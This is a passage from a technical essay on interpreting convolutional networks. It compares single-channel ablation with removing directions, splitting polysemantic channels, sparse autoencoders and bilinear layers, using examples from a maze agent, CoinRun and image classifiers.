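Shapley values can still miss redundancy in large groups of channels. Suppose 11 of a layer's 128 channels are interchangeable. Each time the channels are removed in a random order, only the last of the 11 causes a loss, and on average it is the 118th channel removed. If the network has already failed by then, removing that channel causes no loss, and all 11 get values close to zero.

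### Zeroing sixteen channels in the maze agent

The pair of nearly identical mazes that exposed channel 121 also exposed other channels in the same layer that seem to push the mouse in particular directions. These are the ten that differed most between the two mazes:

| Apparent direction | Channels |
| --- | --- |
| Up | 71, 121 |
| Right | 73 |
| Left | 80, 112 |
| Down | 17, 123 |
| Up or left | 35 |
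| Up or right | 7 |
| Down or left | 21 |

Only channels 73 and 121 have been checked on random mazes. If the other labels are right, zeroing channel 121 leaves three channels that can still push the mouse up.

The researcher who had zeroed channel 121 then zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important in this comparison. The map of the mouse's preferred moves changed a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese instead of the top-right corner. The researcher thought this suggested that the layer spreads the information over many channels, much as eleven channels track the cheese halfway through the network.

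That is plausible, but the 16 channels probably included some that favour each direction, so their effects may have cancelled out. Suppose the whole layer adds 5 to the score for "up" and 4 to the score for "right", and the 16 channels account for 3 of each. Without them the scores are 2 and 1, and the mouse still goes up. Zeroing only the channels that favour "up" would better test whether channels can replace one another. The 16 channels also probably included channel 7, for which zero is a poor replacement value.

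### Channels and directions

When channels mix features, zeroing one channel can corrupt several features, even if no information is redundant. Suppose a network stores two features, x and y, in two channels as x + y and x − y. If x is 3 and y is 1, the channels are 4 and 2. A later layer can recover x as half their sum and y as half their difference. Zeroing the first channel leaves 0 and 2, so the later layer gets x = 1 and y = −1 instead of 3 and 1.

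To remove x alone, we have to subtract 3 from both channels. This leaves 1 and −1, from which the later layer gets x = 0 and y = 1. In general, we can treat the activations at one position as a vector a, with one number per channel, and remove a direction v from it:

a′ = a − ((a · v) / (v · v)) v

Zeroing a channel is the special case where v is 1 in that channel and 0 in all the others.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether channels matter more than random directions. In a late layer of AlexNet and of ResNet-18, they rotated the activations at random, zeroed one coordinate and rotated back, which removes one random direction and leaves the rest intact. Removing a channel did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction did. It also did more damage to overall accuracy, but the difference was so small that they had to magnify the graph's scale 1,000 times to show it.

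However, a channel can easily outperform a random direction without being the whole feature. Suppose that a bed feature lies equally across four of AlexNet's 256 channels in this layer. Zeroing one of the four removes a quarter of the feature's squared length, while zeroing a random direction removes only 1/256 of it on average. So the test shows that channels are better than random directions, but some other direction could be better still.

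The researchers who designed the small network later used for Heist chose directions more carefully. They trained that network on CoinRun, where the agent has to avoid buzzsaws and moving enemies. They looked for combinations of channels that affected the agent's estimate of its chance of success, and identified which objects these combinations responded to. They then edited the next layer's weights so that the layer ignored one combination, and ran each agent on 10,000 levels.

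| Agent | Levels failed by hitting a buzzsaw | Hitting an enemy moving left | Hitting an enemy moving right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits were well targeted but incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels, so the edit achieved about 39% of the effect of invisibility. Repeating the procedure raised this to about half before it harmed the agent's other abilities. The agent must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

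The directions were also close to single channels, so each edit was nearly the same as hiding one channel from the next layer. Because the method could have chosen any combination of channels, the result is good evidence that single channels can have clear roles.

### When one channel serves several features

Channel 1660 in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the two by looking at the layer before. Clocks and cauliflowers activate the channel through largely different inputs, so they could divide those inputs into three groups. Let P be the contribution from inputs that matter mainly for clocks, Q the contribution from those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and R the rest. They built three new channels with the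 values P + R, Q + R and R, and combined them as

(P + R) + (Q + R) − R = P + Q + R

This equals the original activation, so the network's output doesn't change. They did the same for every channel in the layer that met their criterion for mixing. On average, one new channel had 114% of the original activation on pictures of its own class and −9% on pictures of the other, and its partner had 125% and −21%.

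Hesse and colleagues measured the new channels' activations but didn't test the effect of removing them. Zeroing channel 1660 should affect the network's output for both clocks and cauliflowers, while zeroing one of the new channels should mainly affect its output for one of them. If so, splitting the channel would make ablation results easier to interpret. *DUNE* (2026) also splits channels into parts that add up exactly to the original, but it doesn't need class labels because it groups pictures by which earlier channels cause the activation.

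Sparse autoencoders split a whole layer at once. They approximate the activations x at each position as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where b is a constant vector, f_i is the activation of latent i and d_i is its direction. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on five early layers of an ImageNet classifier whose channels other researchers had already catalogued. One well-known family of channels detects curves, each at its own orientation. The autoencoder found latents for orientations that no channel in the family covered.

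Another channel responded to curves at two very different orientations. It split mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on active latents, the third became weaker and the other two stronger, so the split depends partly on a setting the experimenter chooses. Gorton presents these results as examples, and they concern what the latents respond to, not the effects of ablating them. In Heist, for comparison, single latents redirected the agent much as single channels did.

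Latents may also be too small a unit. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the same network, with blocks of up to 16 numbers as units instead of single latents. One block responded to curves at every orientation, and three wave-like patterns accounted for 89% of its variation. On this view, the curve channels and Gorton's latents are both fragments of one larger feature.

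For example, suppose a network stores a curve's angle θ in two channels, as cos θ and sin θ. At 60°, the channels hold 0.50 and 0.87. Zeroing the cosine channel leaves 0 and 0.87, which is how the network would represent a weaker curve at 90°. Every angle between 0° and 180° would become 90°, so the ablation inserts a wrong angle instead of removing the angle. To remove it, we have to zero both channels.

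Fel and colleagues recorded the block's response to artificial curves but didn't ablate the block, so we don't know how much the later layers depend on each part.

### Networks without ReLUs

Another approach is to design a network whose weights are easier to decompose. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, replaced each convolution and its ReLU with two convolutions whose outputs are multiplied. Agents with these layers learned Maze, Heist and two other games about as well as similar agents with ReLUs.

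If x is the patch of input under the filters and u and v are the two filters for one output channel, the output is (u · x)(v · x). We can rewrite this product as a difference of two squares:

(u · x)(v · x) = ¼((u + v) · x)² − ¼((u − v) · x)²

If u and v have the same length, then u + v and u − v are at right angles. They are the channel's eigenfilters, which contribute to the output independently. If the lengths differ, the eigenfilters are slightly different combinations of u and v, but there are never more than two eigenfilters.

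In the maze agent, Oozeer and colleagues kept only the most important eigenfilters for each output channel and removed the others. Each channel has only two eigenfilters, so keeping two was certain to restore full performance because it removed nothing. They say that this way of dividing up the network is uninformative.

The results with fewer eigenfilters are more useful. With one per channel throughout the network, the agent still solved the mazes but took some wrong turns, and with none it failed. When only the last convolutional layer had none, the agent still reached the cheese but needed more steps. These tests used only 20 mazes.

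Oozeer and colleagues also trained a linear probe to detect cheese at one position. They broke its weights into separate combinations of channels. The largest combination accounted for 30% of the variation in the weights, and it took 16 to account for 90%. Information about the cheese therefore seems to extend well beyond any one channel, although a probe can pick up information that the agent doesn't use.

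### Shared scenes and interference

Shu takes the case against single channels further. A simple formula describes how the background shared by a classifier's deep channels cancels. The picture reconstructed from channel i has the form

V_i = C_i B + D_i

where B is a scene that all the channels share, C_i is how strongly channel i contains it, and D_i is what is particular to that channel. Adding the pictures with the classifier's weights w_i for one class gives

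Σ w_i V_i = B Σ w_i C_i + Σ w_i D_i

The shared scene disappears if the first sum is close to zero. On photographs of birds, the bird's area contained about 42.5% of the energy in each of the positive and negative parts, but 72.2% of the energy in their sum.

Single channels could still have clear roles, because a channel can look almost exactly like its neighbours and contribute something different. Suppose two channels have the pictures 10B + D and 10B − D, with weights of +1 and −1, where B and D are equally strong and don't overlap. The shared scene, B, makes up about 99% of each picture's energy, but the weighted sum is 2D, which contains none of it.

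The pictures may also exaggerate how much the channels share. Shu trained the reconstruction method to make the channels' pictures add up to the original photograph, which encourages each one to resemble the whole scene. A mild penalty for spreading energy over the picture made the channels' pictures more concentrated and, on birds, made the combined reconstruction more accurate. The method also evens out the strength of the pictures before applying the classifier's weights, so a nearly inactive channel can contribute as much to the class picture as a strongly active one, even though it adds almost nothing to the class score.

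The ablation experiment avoids these problems because it measures the classifier's output directly. Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked channels by the share of the energy in each channel's picture that fell on the tail. He then zeroed channels of the last stage in that order on other Birman photographs and recorded the average probability the classifier gave the breed.

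| Channels removed | Highest-ranked first | Random order | Lowest-ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The order in which channels are removed matters, and a ranking from one photograph works on other photographs, so the channels aren't interchangeable. But the classifier still gives the right breed a probability of 0.84 after losing the top-ranked 40% of channels, which suggests a lot of redundancy. The experiment covers only one breed and one body part, the tail. Repeating it with a ranking based on the background would show whether the tail is important or whether removing any concentrated channels would have the same effect.

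Shu also kept 10% of the channels in another classifier and retrained the final layer. Accuracy on 100 classes of small photographs fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%, and choosing the 10% at random worked equally well. Because the retrained layer could learn to use whichever channels remained, this shows that the information is available in many channels, but not that the original classifier used it in all of them.

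### What might give a channel a clear role

The bed channel in AlexNet, channel 55 in the maze agent and the path channels in Sokoban have fairly clear roles, while the bilinear agent's cheese probe and Shu's cat classifier depend on many channels. The networks' designs may explain part of the difference.

A ReLU acts on each channel separately, which favors aligning features with channels during training. This effect is weaker if only weighted sums follow a layer, because we could rotate the activations, adjust the next weights to match and get the same output. In the bilinear agent, the next convolution takes the channels as input without a ReLU in between. But ReLUs don't prevent channels from sharing a scene. In Shu's measurements, the shared part made up 95.9% of the energy in ResNet-50, which uses ReLUs, and 77.4% in ConvNeXt, which uses a smoother function. The two figures come from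 different sets of photographs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the nonlinearity.

Recurrence could favour clear roles for single channels. The Sokoban network applies the same weights repeatedly, and its gates update each channel's memory separately. It helps if a channel that marks a planned move at one step means the same thing at the next.

In a network with residual connections, the effect of an edit depends on where it is made. In the bilinear agent, probes on the outputs of the residual blocks detected the cheese almost perfectly, while probes on the convolutions inside the blocks had F1 scores between 0 and 69%. Most of the information apparently bypassed those convolutions, so an edit there could miss it. Removing residual connections from the CoinRun network and using fewer convolutional layers concentrated the features for objects in one layer. Its designers thought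 the number of layers mattered most. However, the maze agent has 15 convolutional layers and residual connections, and editing channel 55 can still redirect it, so neither having many layers nor having residual connections prevents a channel from having a clear role.

How many of a network's features make sense also depends on its training. The CoinRun paper trained agents on different numbers of levels and judged their features. About 20% made sense with 100 levels, and 84% with 100,000. The judgements were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, but the difference is large.

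These networks also differ in size and task, so comparing them can't show which part of the design is responsible. A better experiment would train several maze agents that differ only in their nonlinearity or residual connections, then repeat Zhou and colleagues' rotation test on each. If ReLUs give channels their roles, then in the agents with ReLUs, removing a channel should do more damage than removing a random direction, and this gap should be smaller in the bilinear agents.
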